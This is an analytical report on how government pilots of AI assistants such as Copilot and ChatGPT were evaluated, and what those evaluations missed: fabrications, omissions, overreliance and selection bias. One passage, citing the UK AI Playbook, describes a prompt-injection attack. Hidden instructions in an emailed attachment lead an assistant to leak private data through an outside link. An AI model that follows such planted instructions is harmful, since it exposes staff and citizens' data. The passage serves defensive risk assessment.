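# Evaluating generative AI pilots in government: what published trials measured and what they missed

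## Government assistant pilots and the terms used to judge them

A government AI assistant is a tool that drafts, summarises, searches or answers questions for staff. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how writing is likely to continue. Government trials have repeatedly tested two products: Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

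Since 2024, governments in Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States and elsewhere have piloted generative AI assistants. A pilot is a time-limited trial with a limited group of staff, held before a decision on wider use. Several governments published evaluations afterwards. The most widely repeated figures were minutes saved per day and the share of staff who liked the tool. Far less attention went to how often the assistant wrote something false and how often staff failed to correct it.

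### How an assistant summarises a file

An official deciding whether a family must repay a benefit overpayment might ask an assistant for a one-page summary of a ninety-page file of forms, letters and phone notes. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), the Government Digital Service's report on a large British trial, describes how Copilot handles such a request. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the documents the official already has permission to open, extracts passages that look relevant and passes them to the language model along with the request. The model writes the summary one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of everything before it. The summary is an output, meaning any single piece of text, analysis or other material that an assistant produces.

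That basic procedure does not check the finished sentence against the file. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says language models are "trained to predict patterns rather than understand facts". The likely wording is usually also true, because the model has the relevant passages to work from, and this is why the tools are useful. But if the family in most overpayment cases signs an agreement to repay in instalments, a sentence stating that this family signed one on 4 March is very probable, and the model may write it even though the family signed nothing. False content presented as fact in this way is a fabrication, which many evaluations call a hallucination. Readers cannot detect it from grammar or tone, because the same process produced the true sentences around it.

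An omission is a fact that matters to the task but is missing from the output. For example, page 61 of the file might hold a social worker's letter explaining that the mother reported her new job on time and the benefits office lost the form. The search may miss the letter because its wording does not resemble the request, or the model may receive it and leave it out when condensing ninety pages into one. A summary has to leave out nearly everything, so a missing fact is a fault only if it matters to the decision being made, and the official may have told the model no more than a sentence about that decision.

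Omissions are harder to notice than inventions. An official who doubts the invented agreement can look for a signed copy, but nothing in the summary would prompt a search for the missing letter. A summary can therefore point to the wrong decision even when every statement in it is true and traceable to a real document. The only sure way to discover the gap is to read the file, which is the work the assistant was supposed to remove. Tracing a statement to its source can also be difficult. Participants in the British trial found that Copilot "agents", customised versions of the tool, struggled to identify which documents in a folder an answer was based on.

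### Where the pilots came from

After OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, any official with a browser could try it. Governments wanted to deploy a version quickly under their own contracts and security rules. Australia announced a six-month trial of Copilot in November 2023, choosing it largely because existing contracts with Microsoft allowed quick deployment. Pennsylvania opened a ChatGPT pilot in January 2024, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI*. In Britain, the Government Digital Service, the central technology office, gave Copilot to 20,000 employees in twelve organisations from the end of September to the end of December 2024. None had previously had more than 300 licences.

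These early pilots mostly tested a product that had already been chosen, so they could show how one tool did but not whether another would have done better. In Japan's 2026 pilot, by contrast, staff at several ministries see answers from different models in random order without learning which model wrote them, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova*.

A central digital agency or a department's own technology office typically commissions the pilot, and often it would also run the tool afterwards. Evaluators vary more. The Government Digital Service evaluated its own trial, which it had set up as part of a government initiative to drive AI adoption. A monitoring team inside the Department for Business and Trade's digital directorate carried out *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Australia hired a consultancy, Nous Group. Pennsylvania worked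 with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and partnered with the vendor, OpenAI.

Vendors play a part even when others write the evaluation. Both British evaluations took their usage counts from Microsoft's own dashboard. When the Australian evaluation came out, Puthucode, a Microsoft manager, wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants* that Copilot "is popular with users, delivers significant productivity gains", whereas the Digital Transformation Agency had written of "perceived improvements".

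Internal evaluations can be trustworthy too. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot and found no evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity. But there is still political pressure to report success. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* quotes Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, who could think of no politician who would enjoy announcing that a pilot had been a mistake.

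A pilot usually ends with a decision about whether to buy licences, and for how many people. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 trial* says its findings should inform decisions on investment, training and policy. Pennsylvania began acquiring a suite of tools after its pilot. Licences are cheap enough that time savings alone can easily justify buying them. Pennsylvania pays $25 a month for each of its 721 ChatGPT Enterprise users, about $216,000 a year, and at ordinary office wages an employee who saves an hour or so a month has covered the cost. This calculation leaves out the harm caused by a wrong decision about somebody's benefits.

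### How far use has spread

Live use, meaning use of an assistant in ordinary work after a pilot has ended, has grown quickly. The biggest case is the US military. The Pentagon had 80,000 staff on commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million by the following June, according to its chief technology officer (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). At the start of September, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the Pentagon's platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users in a workforce of three million (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to...*). Later that month, Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single week (2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

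Civilian governments are also expanding access to AI assistants. Pennsylvania has gone from 175 pilot users to more than 3,000, with 6,000 more employees in the required training, and Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch. The US government's purchasing agency has a deal for ChatGPT through 2028, with a price that will now depend on consumption (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Abu Dhabi's Copilot rollout has reached 35,000 civil servants (Telecompaper, *Abu Dhabi government rolls out Copilot to 35,000 civil servants*), and Monaco expects to give every public employee an assistant from 2027 (Brodie, 2026, *AI assistant planned for every government employee in Monaco by 2027*). Japan still uses the word pilot, but very loosely, since the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale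 Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”* describes access for about 100,000 employees from 29 May 2026 and a goal of around 180,000.

Access to AI tools does not guarantee use, and use is uneven. In a trade union survey of more than 2,000 British civil service managers, nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administration, according to Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service*. In a national training programme in the United States, nearly two-thirds of participants had no workplace experience with generative AI (McCue, 2026, *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report...*).

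The think tank Re:State surveyed 1,265 British civil servants in 2025 and found that 30% used AI at work. *Why we need a Scaling State* (Hill, 2026) reports that 59% of those users at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. A government that declines to buy an AI assistant may therefore still have AI errors in its work, with no record of them.

### Four questions that reports tend to merge

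The Pentagon's chief technology officer says that AI can cut the time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. Another Pentagon official, Jacob Glassman, asked a short-staffed team to produce such a report with GenAI.mil, and the team said it was the best they had written in five years. These accounts combine speed, enthusiasm and quality, but the evidence for quality is the opinion of the people who used the tool. Rogelberg, who retells them, adds that it is still unclear whether the work is any good.

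It helps to separate four questions: whether staff like the assistant, whether it saves time, whether the finished work is correct, and whether anyone is harmed. A pilot can find that staff like the assistant and that it saves time without examining accuracy or harm.

Liking is the easiest to measure, because an evaluator only has to ask. In the British cross-government trial, 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. Some of the most positive comments came from staff with dyslexia or dyspraxia, who found writing emails much less of a struggle. These responses are useful evidence of how staff experience their work, but staff can like a tool that produces incorrect letters.

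Most published figures on time saved are self-reports, meaning that they come from what participants say in a survey, diary or interview. Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* reports that 27% of British civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour a week, but nobody timed them. To find out whether the assistant made the difference, evaluators need a comparison group, meaning similar staff without the assistant, whose results show what would have happened anyway. If a team with Copilot goes from closing 45 cases a week to 50, and a similar team without it does the same, Copilot probably did not cause the rise.

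Staff can also save time without getting more done. The Department for Business and Trade found small time savings on most tasks, but the six colleagues without licences whom it interviewed had not noticed any rise in productivity among those who had them. Hill compares that result with the 26 minutes a day saved in the cross-government trial and the 19 minutes at the Department for Work and Pensions, and concludes that how departments roll out the software matters. That may be true, but the evaluators were not all measuring the same thing. The 26 minutes is an average of staff estimates, while the trade department's conclusion is about what happened to the time saved, so the results may differ partly because the evaluators asked different questions.

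Someone has to check the finished work to establish whether it is right. One method is blind marking, in which markers score work against a mark scheme without knowing whether the assistant was used. For example, a senior caseworker might score forty summaries of benefit files without being told which twenty were written with Copilot. Without a check like this, evaluators rely on what users happened to notice. In the cross-government trial, accuracy appears mainly as a worry that participants raised in comments and focus groups. The trade department's respondents reported seeing hallucinations, and its evaluators found that staff checked outputs inconsistently. Such reports leave out any errors that employees didn't spot.

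Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, as when the official in the benefits case copies the invented instalment agreement into the decision letter. Evaluators can test for it with a planted error, a known mistake put into a test output to see whether staff notice. They might change one date in a summary, give it to fifty caseworkers and count how many correct it. Sharma raises the same issue about Pennsylvania's promise to keep a "human in the loop", asking whether the people doing the checking have the training to identify subtle errors.

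The residual error rate, the figure that matters most to the public, is the share of finished work that still contains an assistant's error after staff have checked it. In the simplest case, where each letter is based on one output, it is the share of outputs with an error multiplied by the share of those that staff miss. If 10% of drafts contain an error and staff miss three in ten of them, 3% of letters contain an error when sent. Suppose a better model cuts the share of drafts with an error to 4%, but staff trust it more and miss three in four. The residual rate is still 3%, even though testing the model alone would show a large improvement.

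Harm is separate from accuracy, since a wrong name in the notes of an internal meeting may hurt nobody and an accurate output can do damage. The Government Digital Service warns that Copilot's search may show users files they should never have had access to, so a correct answer to a casual question could include a colleague's medical history. Staff surveys also often don't reach the people harmed. Rogelberg reports, from court documents, that the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office once led by Elon Musk, used ChatGPT to flag diversity initiatives that received federal money, and cancelled one museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system. The staff involved may well have saved hours and enjoyed using the tool, so a survey of them could have recorded a success.

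## What official guidance asks for and what the evaluations asked

In December 2024, the month Britain's 20,000-person Copilot trial ended, the British government published guidance on evaluating AI tools. The Evaluation Task Force's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools* introduced it as an annex to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's evaluation handbook. Most of the other official guidance on testing AI came later, so few designers of the early pilots could have followed it. The guidance is still a reasonable yardstick for those pilots, because random allocation, comparison groups and expert marking were standard in evaluation long before ChatGPT.

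### Britain's model pilot

The UK Government's annex, *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, includes a hypothetical pilot much like the real ones. A department has an assistant that summarises documents for the civil servants who write ministers' briefing notes. The evaluators list these civil servants, pick some at random to receive the assistant and keep the rest as a comparison group. Both groups fill in a survey at the start, then record how many notes they write and how long they spend on them.

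Next, the evaluators randomly select notes from both groups. A line manager and an independent expert score each note for accuracy and quality, using a scheme fixed in advance. The manager may well know who had the assistant, but the expert does not. Finally, the evaluators randomly select some of the assistant's outputs, look for fabrications and check "whether any of this false information was used in the final briefing statements".

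That last check is the best idea in the guidance, because a single sample shows both how often the assistant fabricates something and how often staff miss it. But 200 outputs are probably too few. If 20 of them contained a fabrication and six of those fabrications reached a minister, the miss rate would be 30%, but with only 20 fabrications the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%. Planting errors is one way to get more cases without reading thousands of summaries. The check also covers only false statements, so it would not count omissions. An expert marking the finished note might notice one, but only if they knew what was in the source documents.

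The guidance then gives invented results for the pilot. Staff with the assistant spend 3 hours 15 minutes on a note and staff without it spend 4 hours 55 minutes, while the experts score the two groups' notes at 80% and 81%. The department decides to give the assistant to more people. The imaginary pilot is well designed, and its plan included a fabrication check as a safety measure, but the guidance gives no result for that check.

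Readers can notice a gap like that if evaluators publish their plan before they have results, which is called pre-registration. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) describes a revision of the handbook that encourages pre-registration in proportion to the size of the evaluation. The revision also adds material on AI, but it is about evaluators using AI in their own work.

A second invented case in the same guidance deals with harm to the public. Two groups of officers each assess about 20,000 grant applications, one with the help of an AI system and one without. The group with the system rejects 10% (2,000 applications), and the other rejects 5% (1,000). The evaluators count successful appeals to check whether the extra rejections were correct. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups, and the guidance takes this as a sign that officers using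 the system did not reject more legitimate applications. That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, because the same share of twice as many rejections means that twice as many were overturned.

But when one group of officers rejects twice as many applicants, the same overturn rate means twice as many overturned rejections. If appeals overturned 4% of rejections in each group, officers with the system wrongly rejected at least 80 applicants and officers without it at least 40. Neither figure includes people who had a good case but never appealed. Anyone evaluating an assistant in benefits or asylum work should report wrongful rejections per thousand applications as well as the share of rejections overturned.

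### Tests of the assistant itself

The Evaluation Task Force's guidance covers what happens when an organisation introduces an AI tool, but not technical tests of the software. The main British manual for those tests is the AI Playbook from the UK Government (2025), published that February. It tells departments to test a product fully before deployment and keep checking it in live use. It also tells them to set measures of accuracy, try the system on extreme or rare cases, and run red teaming exercises, in which testers try to make the system fail.

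Departments should also compare the system's performance for different groups of people. In the benefits example, testers could run the same file through the assistant under different names, or with a disability added, and see whether the summary then leaves things out. The Playbook acknowledges that a department may have to intrude on people's privacy by collecting personal details to find out whether a tool treats them fairly.

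The Playbook is unusually specific about exposed information. It advises departments to review who can open which files before they switch an assistant on, and to keep reviewing this afterwards, because the assistant's search can turn up files that staff should never have been able to open. The Playbook also describes an attack in which a hacker emails a government employee an attachment containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads the attachment while summarising the inbox, follows the instructions and puts private data into a link to an outside website. Some software automatically loads previews of such links, so the data can leave without the employee clicking. The Playbook rates this attack as unlikely but high in impact.

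It covers overreliance in less detail. It warns that staff who depend too heavily on generated text may spread misinformation or create legal problems, and it tells departments to train users not to trust outputs uncritically. For high-impact work, it also says that the people reviewing outputs must be able to "effectively identify risks and intervene". A test with planted errors could show whether reviewers have this ability, which a training certificate does not establish.

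Britain added a testing framework in September 2025. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a central government technology team, presents it as a set of modules in line with the Playbook. The framework's text, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, distinguishes tests of the model from tests of the whole system in real conditions. The difference matters a great deal for an assistant that searches files. A tester who gives the model all ninety pages of the benefits file may find that it summarises them well, but only a test of the whole system would show that the search never found the social worker's letter on page 61.

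None of this guarantees that a pilot's evaluators will count errors. The UK Government's *How-tos and resources*, a 2026 collection that updates the Playbook, describes its advice on measurement as covering "quality, efficiency, and user satisfaction", and lists security and risks separately. In a department, that separation can mean that one team publishes figures on benefits while another writes a risk assessment without figures. *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) tries to partly address this with a guide to identifying and tracking the unintended consequences of adopting AI. It was published by Government Communications, which built an assistant for government communications staff.

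The Australian Government's *Statement 12*, on success criteria for AI systems, gives more guidance on choosing measures. It tells teams to consider what each measure can and cannot show, and to use several complementary ones. Its examples cover productivity, fairness between groups and technical performance, including BLEU, which scores a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text. A summary that changed a letter's date from 4 March to 4 May would lose almost nothing on BLEU, but the error could make the family in the benefits case lose an appeal.

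### Questions for the people who approve pilots

The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, wrote its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) for a different audience, the members of audit and risk committees, who oversee AI projects without running them. The guide advises organisations to start with small, low-risk uses and to treat a pilot as a way of learning. It also tells government to expect failures.

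Much of the guide consists of questions that a committee might put to management. One is: "Is the pilot managing risks around data quality, security, bias and accountability?" A project manager can answer yes to that without providing any figures. The guide also says the committee should ask how the organisation will decide, on evidence, whether to stop, scale or redesign the pilot, and how it will score success. These questions are harder to evade because answering them properly means writing down in advance what error rate would be too high.

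The guide also lists overreliance, but under workforce and culture rather than in its questions about pilots. A committee working through the guide could approve a pilot that doesn't test whether staff catch mistakes, and only consider the subject when discussing training plans. A pilot is the easiest time to find out, and waiting is risky because, as the National Audit Office itself warns, pilots can drift into live use without proper controls.

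The auditors are also sceptical about adding up small time savings. They argue that speeding up one step may not speed up the whole process if the work then waits for approval, and that a few scattered minutes rarely give anyone a usable block of time. An evaluator who follows this advice would count completed cases as well as minutes saved.

### The American exemption for pilots

OMB, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in 2025. Unlike most of the British guidance, it sets minimum requirements, and an agency that does not meet them must stop using the AI. The requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

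Agencies must follow seven minimum practices. They must test the AI before deployment, write an impact assessment and have an independent reviewer in the agency examine it, and monitor the AI once it is running. They must also train and assess the staff who operate the AI and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision must have access to a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and users and the public must have a way to comment.

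Pilots are exempt, on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- People who may interact with the AI can, when possible, opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
- The agency applies the minimum practices anyway "where practicable".

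The last condition narrows the exemption considerably. An agency that can run a hundred test files through an assistant before the pilot has no obvious reason not to. OMB explains how to test a product when the vendor keeps the code secret. The agency can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. But the memorandum defines neither "practicable" nor "limited scale", and the officer who certifies the pilot is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. The opt-out may not cover everyone affected, either. A caseworker who interacts with the assistant may be able to decline it, but the claimant whose file the caseworker summarises with it might never learn that it exists.

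Many pilots of office assistants would not need the exemption, because tidying up emails is not high-impact. The benefits case is harder to classify. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding whether someone remains eligible for benefits, and says it can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. The summary is probably a principal basis if the official reads only the summary, but probably not if the official reads the file and uses the summary as a reminder. The classification therefore depends on how far staff rely on the tool, and an agency that has not measured this cannot be confident that it has classified the tool correctly.

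The memorandum does not bind state governments. Pennsylvania set its own standard in a September 2023 executive order, which directed agencies to weigh generative AI against ten values, including accuracy, fairness, privacy and safety.

### What eleven evaluations measured

The table below compares eleven evaluations with that yardstick. Six are of the Copilot and ChatGPT trials in the previous section, counting the Australian Treasury's separate study of its own staff. The others concern:

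- a ChatGPT pilot at the North Carolina Treasurer's office
- Redbox, an assistant built inside the British government and used by the Department for Business and Trade
- the Home Office's tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching country information
- Justice Transcribe, which turns recorded conversations into notes for probation officers
- Gennai, the Japanese government's own AI platform

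In the table, "measured" means that the evaluators counted, timed, scored or tested something, or took it from system logs. "Asked" means that participants or their managers reported it in a survey, focus group or interview. "Absent" means that the full evaluation describes neither a question nor a test. This code appears only in Pennsylvania's row, the only one coded from a full evaluation. A question mark means that summaries and descriptions of method do not show whether, or how, the evaluators covered the point, so it is not evidence that they neglected it.

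| Evaluation | Usage | Satisfaction | Time | Errors recalled by users | Errors found by marking | Overreliance tested | Inappropriate outputs | Exposed information | Effects on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, whole of government | ? | Asked | Asked | Asked | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Australian Treasury | ? | Asked | Asked | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Pennsylvania | Asked | Asked | Asked | Asked | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
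| North Carolina Treasurer | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| UK cross-government experiment | Measured | Asked | Asked | Asked | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Business and Trade, Copilot | Measured | ? | ? | Asked | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Business and Trade, Redbox | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Work and Pensions | ? | Asked | Asked | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Home Office asylum tools | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
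| Justice Transcribe | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Japan, Gennai | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Some of the open cells cover topics that evaluators did study. The Department for Business and Trade, for example, studied time savings. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the department's evaluators wrote that savings "were observed", which could mean that tasks were timed or that staff estimated the savings.

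In the six rows with any known entries, evaluators mostly asked people what they thought. Usage is the only thing they definitely measured, in the two British trials that drew on Microsoft's dashboard. Asking people is the right way to assess satisfaction and gives some initial evidence about errors, but it can't provide the data for the marking or overreliance columns.

### How the questions were worded

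According to the Australian Government's *Appendix A*, the government wanted its trial to determine whether generative AI "could be implemented in a safe and responsible way". The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* had a similar aim, "whether it could be implemented safely". These are proper questions about risk, but neither wording specifies what kind of harm or rate of error would make the answer no.

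The questions about benefits are more concrete, and they are about perceptions. The Australian Government's *Appendix B* sets out an objective of determining whether Copilot improves productivity, including efficiency and the quality of outputs. Consultants at Nous Group wrote questions to guide the work, including "What are the perceived effects of Copilot on APS [Australian Public Service] employees?" and "What are the perceived productivity benefits of Copilot?" The word "perceived" is accurate, but asking only about perceived benefits cannot establish actual ones, however many people answer.

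The Australian Government's *Methodological limitations* reports input from more than 2,000 participants in over 45 agencies, enough for a margin of error of five percentage points on reported proportions. That margin describes how far the answers might differ from those of a larger group of similar staff. It would be the same even if every respondent had overestimated the time saved. The evaluators also compared their productivity findings with other evaluations and outside research where they could. This is a useful check, but a weak one where those studies also relied on staff estimates instead of timing or marking the work.

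Nous also asked managers a question closely related to oversight. The Australian Government's *Evaluation findings* reports that 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot outputs. But recognising Copilot's writing is a different skill from catching its errors, so this figure doesn't show how many managers would notice an invented date.

In Britain, the Government Digital Service (GDS) wanted to know whether AI tools improve the quality of tasks and reduce the time they take. It surveyed users towards the end of the cross-government trial, collected open-ended feedback forms and ran five focus groups with different kinds of user. It also gathered "success stories", which can help colleagues find good uses for a tool but leave out failures, such as a letter sent with a false statement in it. Asking for failure stories as well would have taken about as much effort.

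The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) describes an evaluation that asked a lot but covered nothing on the right-hand side of the table. Participants received a survey every other week for about eight weeks and another at the end of the pilot. The researchers invited all of them to weekly focus groups and interviewed some one-to-one in the first phase. Over the year they collected 599 survey responses. They asked what participants used ChatGPT for, which uses helped most and when it had fallen short of expectations. The evaluators put inaccuracy first in their list of barriers to use, but the errors participants described, including invented legal cases and web links, were all ones that somebody had caught.

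Employees said that in their most helpful uses of ChatGPT, the output needed only minimal review. The outputs may have been good, but employees who trusted the tool too much would have said the same, and the evaluators can't tell the two apart from the survey answers. Having a colleague mark thirty of those outputs would have shown which it was.

The "absent" codes in Pennsylvania's row involve some judgement. Participants had doubts about what data they could safely type in, but nobody seems to have checked whether ChatGPT revealed anything it shouldn't have. One participant said the tool had changed their gender when they tried to make an avatar. The evaluators present this as a difficulty with image generation and describe no question about offensive or discriminatory outputs. The use cases include a public health campaign and rules for state contractors, but the evaluation covers how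 these tasks went for the employees, not how they affected the public.

### Evaluations that went further

Several of these evaluations did more than hand out licences and ask people whether they liked the tool, contrary to the usual criticism. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had 3,549 staff on its trial. DWP (2026) surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a separate comparison group, used statistical models to estimate the difference between them, and added interviews. The outcomes were still based on opinion, including how good staff thought their own work was. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction and...* notes that the evaluators acknowledged this, and also that they had no data from before the trial and that the department had not allocated licences at random.

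The Department for Business and Trade also measured more than satisfaction. It interviewed colleagues without licences and examined how consistently staff checked outputs, but it did not test whether staff caught errors. Japan's blind comparison of models addressed a different bias by preventing a model's famous name from influencing opinions of its answers.

The most promising standard questions come from i.AI, a British government team that builds AI tools for the public sector. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* lists measures the team tracks across all its tools, including time, satisfaction and quality. i.AI defines quality as how accurate a tool's outputs are "compared to a human performing the same task". Few pilots measure how often people get things wrong without AI, and an AI tool's error rate is hard to interpret without that figure. For example, an assistant that gets 5% of case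 summaries wrong would be more accurate than caseworkers who get 8% wrong.

Even this comparison leaves out the arrangement that governments use, in which a person checks what the assistant has written. Together, the caseworker and the assistant might get 2% wrong if the caseworker reads carefully, or 5% if the caseworker has stopped reading the file.

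## Choosing participants and a comparison group

A department with 200 licences and 5,000 staff has to decide who gets one. Most departments have asked for volunteers, which is quick and gives the software to people who will probably use it. But a pilot made up of volunteers over-represents the staff most likely to do well with an assistant, a problem known as selection bias.

Suppose some benefits caseworkers volunteer to pilot an AI assistant. Beforehand, the volunteers take 60 minutes to summarise a file and their colleagues take 70. By the end, the volunteers take 52 minutes with the assistant, and their colleagues take 67 without it because the department simplified a form halfway through. Comparing the two groups only at the end gives a saving of 15 minutes, while comparing only the volunteers before and after gives 8. With both a comparison group and a baseline (a measurement taken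 before the trial), an evaluator can subtract the 3 minutes that the colleagues gained anyway from the volunteers' 8 and estimate a saving of 5.

Even 5 minutes may be too high. The subtraction assumes that the volunteers would have improved at the same pace as everyone else without the assistant, but people who volunteer for new software may have been about to find a shortcut of their own. Random allocation removes the need for that assumption. If the department draws names at random and the groups are large enough, both groups will have similar proportions of fast and slow staff, and of keen and reluctant staff.

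Surveys add another bias, because staff who gave up on a tool have little reason to answer questions about it. If 60 of 100 participants like the assistant, and 40 of those 60 reply but only 10 of the other 40 do, the survey will show 80% approval instead of 60%. A larger pilot with the same response rates would still show 80%, with a smaller margin of error.

The most common design choices, recruiting volunteers and relying on voluntary surveys, mostly make an assistant look better than it is. Some others make it look worse. A short trial measures people while they are still learning to use the assistant, and unreported use of ChatGPT in the comparison group shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

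### Australia's whole-of-government trial

Australia's trial ran from 1 January to 30 June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024) says it made Copilot available to over 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies, while the evaluation gives 5,765 licences in 56 agencies. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial leader to direct DTA AI strategy* gives 7,769 licences, 5,765 users and 60 agencies, so the agency's figure may count licences and the evaluation's may count people.

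The central agency bought the licences and left each agency to assign them, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Copilot evaluation briefing* (2024). Staff volunteered or their agencies chose them. The trial had no comparison group. Of the staff who responded before using Copilot, 73% were already optimistic about it and 66% were familiar with generative AI.

The headline results come from different numbers of people:

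| Finding | Result | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to keep using Copilot after the trial | 86% (5% disagreed) | 827 |
| Used it daily | 32% | 811 |
| Used it a few times a week | 46% | 811 |
| Used it a few times a month, or not at all | 22% | 811 |
| Optimistic about Copilot at the end | 77% | 330 |

The table draws on the Digital Transformation Agency's *Employee-related outcomes*, which also reports that 69% of respondents agreed that Copilot made them faster and 61% that it improved the quality of their work. Up to 7% said it added time to their activities. Some participants who used it only a few times a month had stopped after a poor first experience, or because checking and editing the output took longer than writing it themselves.

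Although only a third used Copilot every day, 86% of respondents wanted to continue, perhaps because someone else was paying for the licence. Non-response may also have inflated this figure. About 711 of the 5,765 users said they wanted to continue. If half of those who didn't answer felt the same way, the share among all users would be 55%. The non-respondents' views are unknown, but the evaluators thought a positive bias likely.

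The 77% also can't be compared directly with the 73% who were optimistic beforehand, because the 73% comes from 1,386 people and the 77% from the 330 who answered both surveys. Among those 330, optimism did rise slightly, but most of their more specific expectations fell. Agreement that Copilot would let them spend less time on email fell by 32%, and agreement that it would let them attend fewer meetings fell by 54%, both from low starting levels.

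The baseline is also flawed. According to the Australian Government, agencies received licences between 1 January and 1 April, and the "pre-use" survey opened on 29 February, so some respondents could have been using Copilot for weeks before they answered. Their answers would have raised the baseline and hidden part of the improvement if they already liked Copilot, or lowered the baseline and overstated the improvement if the novelty had already worn off.

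The mix of respondents also changed. Replies fell from 1,556 before use to 1,159 in a short mid-trial survey and 831 at the end, and some agencies dropped out while others joined. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* lists 100 replies from the Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation in the first survey and none in the last. Replies from the Department of Finance rose from fewer than five to 107. The last survey also included 55 people from the Digital Transformation Agency, which was running the trial. An evaluator who compared all the answers from the first survey with all those from the last would partly be comparing different agencies.

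Senior staff and technologists were heavily over-represented. According to the Australian Government, information technology staff make up 5% of the public service but were 22% of final respondents. Service delivery staff, who deal with the public, make up a quarter of the workforce but were only 4% of respondents. The trial therefore provides the least evidence about the jobs in which a false statement is most likely to reach a citizen.

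The imbalances between grades would have biased the results in both directions. Senior executives were overrepresented and were the keenest to keep Copilot, at 93%. But some junior grades that reported among the largest time savings were underrepresented, which would have lowered the average saving.

The evidence from managers is weaker than it looks. The Australian Government reports that around 65% of managers observed a rise in their team's productivity, but 61% could not confidently identify Copilot outputs, and those managers were poorly placed to attribute the rise to Copilot. The 61% figure comes from the mid-trial survey, which went to trial participants, so the managers who answered it were in the trial themselves. The summary of findings does not give the number of managers who responded.

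The evaluators named selection bias, survey fatigue, reliance on self-assessment and the uneven start as limitations. They also noted that Microsoft released 60 updates during the trial, which agencies installed at different times or not at all, so participants were not all judging the same version of the product.

In publicity for the trial, Lucy Poole, a general manager at the Digital Transformation Agency, said participants saved an average of an hour a day and that "40% of that time" went to activities such as mentoring and team building. But the evaluators had found that 40% of respondents moved some time to higher-value work, not that 40% of the time saved went there. The agency's *Key insights* describes the time savings as approximate, and probably an upper bound, because they assume that staff do the tasks every day.

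### The Treasury's 14 weeks

The Australian Treasury joined the same trial late, to avoid disrupting work on the national budget, and had its own evaluation. Its pilot ran from 20 May to 23 August 2024 with 218 staff, who applied to take part and said how they intended to use Copilot. They also had to attend an induction session, check who could open their shared files and score at least 80% on a knowledge test. These requirements could easily have led staff who were mildly curious but short of time to drop out. In the survey before the trial, 79% of respondents had at least minimal experience of generative AI in their personal lives.

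The Australian Centre for Evaluation, a specialist unit inside the Treasury, surveyed participants before and after the Copilot trial. It received 153 replies to the first survey and 136 to the second, and 100 people answered both. It also ran five short surveys during the trial, held focus groups, collected case studies and technical complaints, and heard from 49 managers. The evaluation had no comparison group, which the Centre said prevented it from attributing changes to Copilot.

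Treasury's Copilot pilot began the week after the budget. Officials may well feel less stressed in August than in May whatever software they use, and a survey of participants alone could not separate that change from any effect of Copilot. The evaluators found slight improvements in wellbeing but did not attribute them to Copilot. Asking similar staff without licences the same questions in the same weeks would have shown how much of the change was due to the end of the budget.

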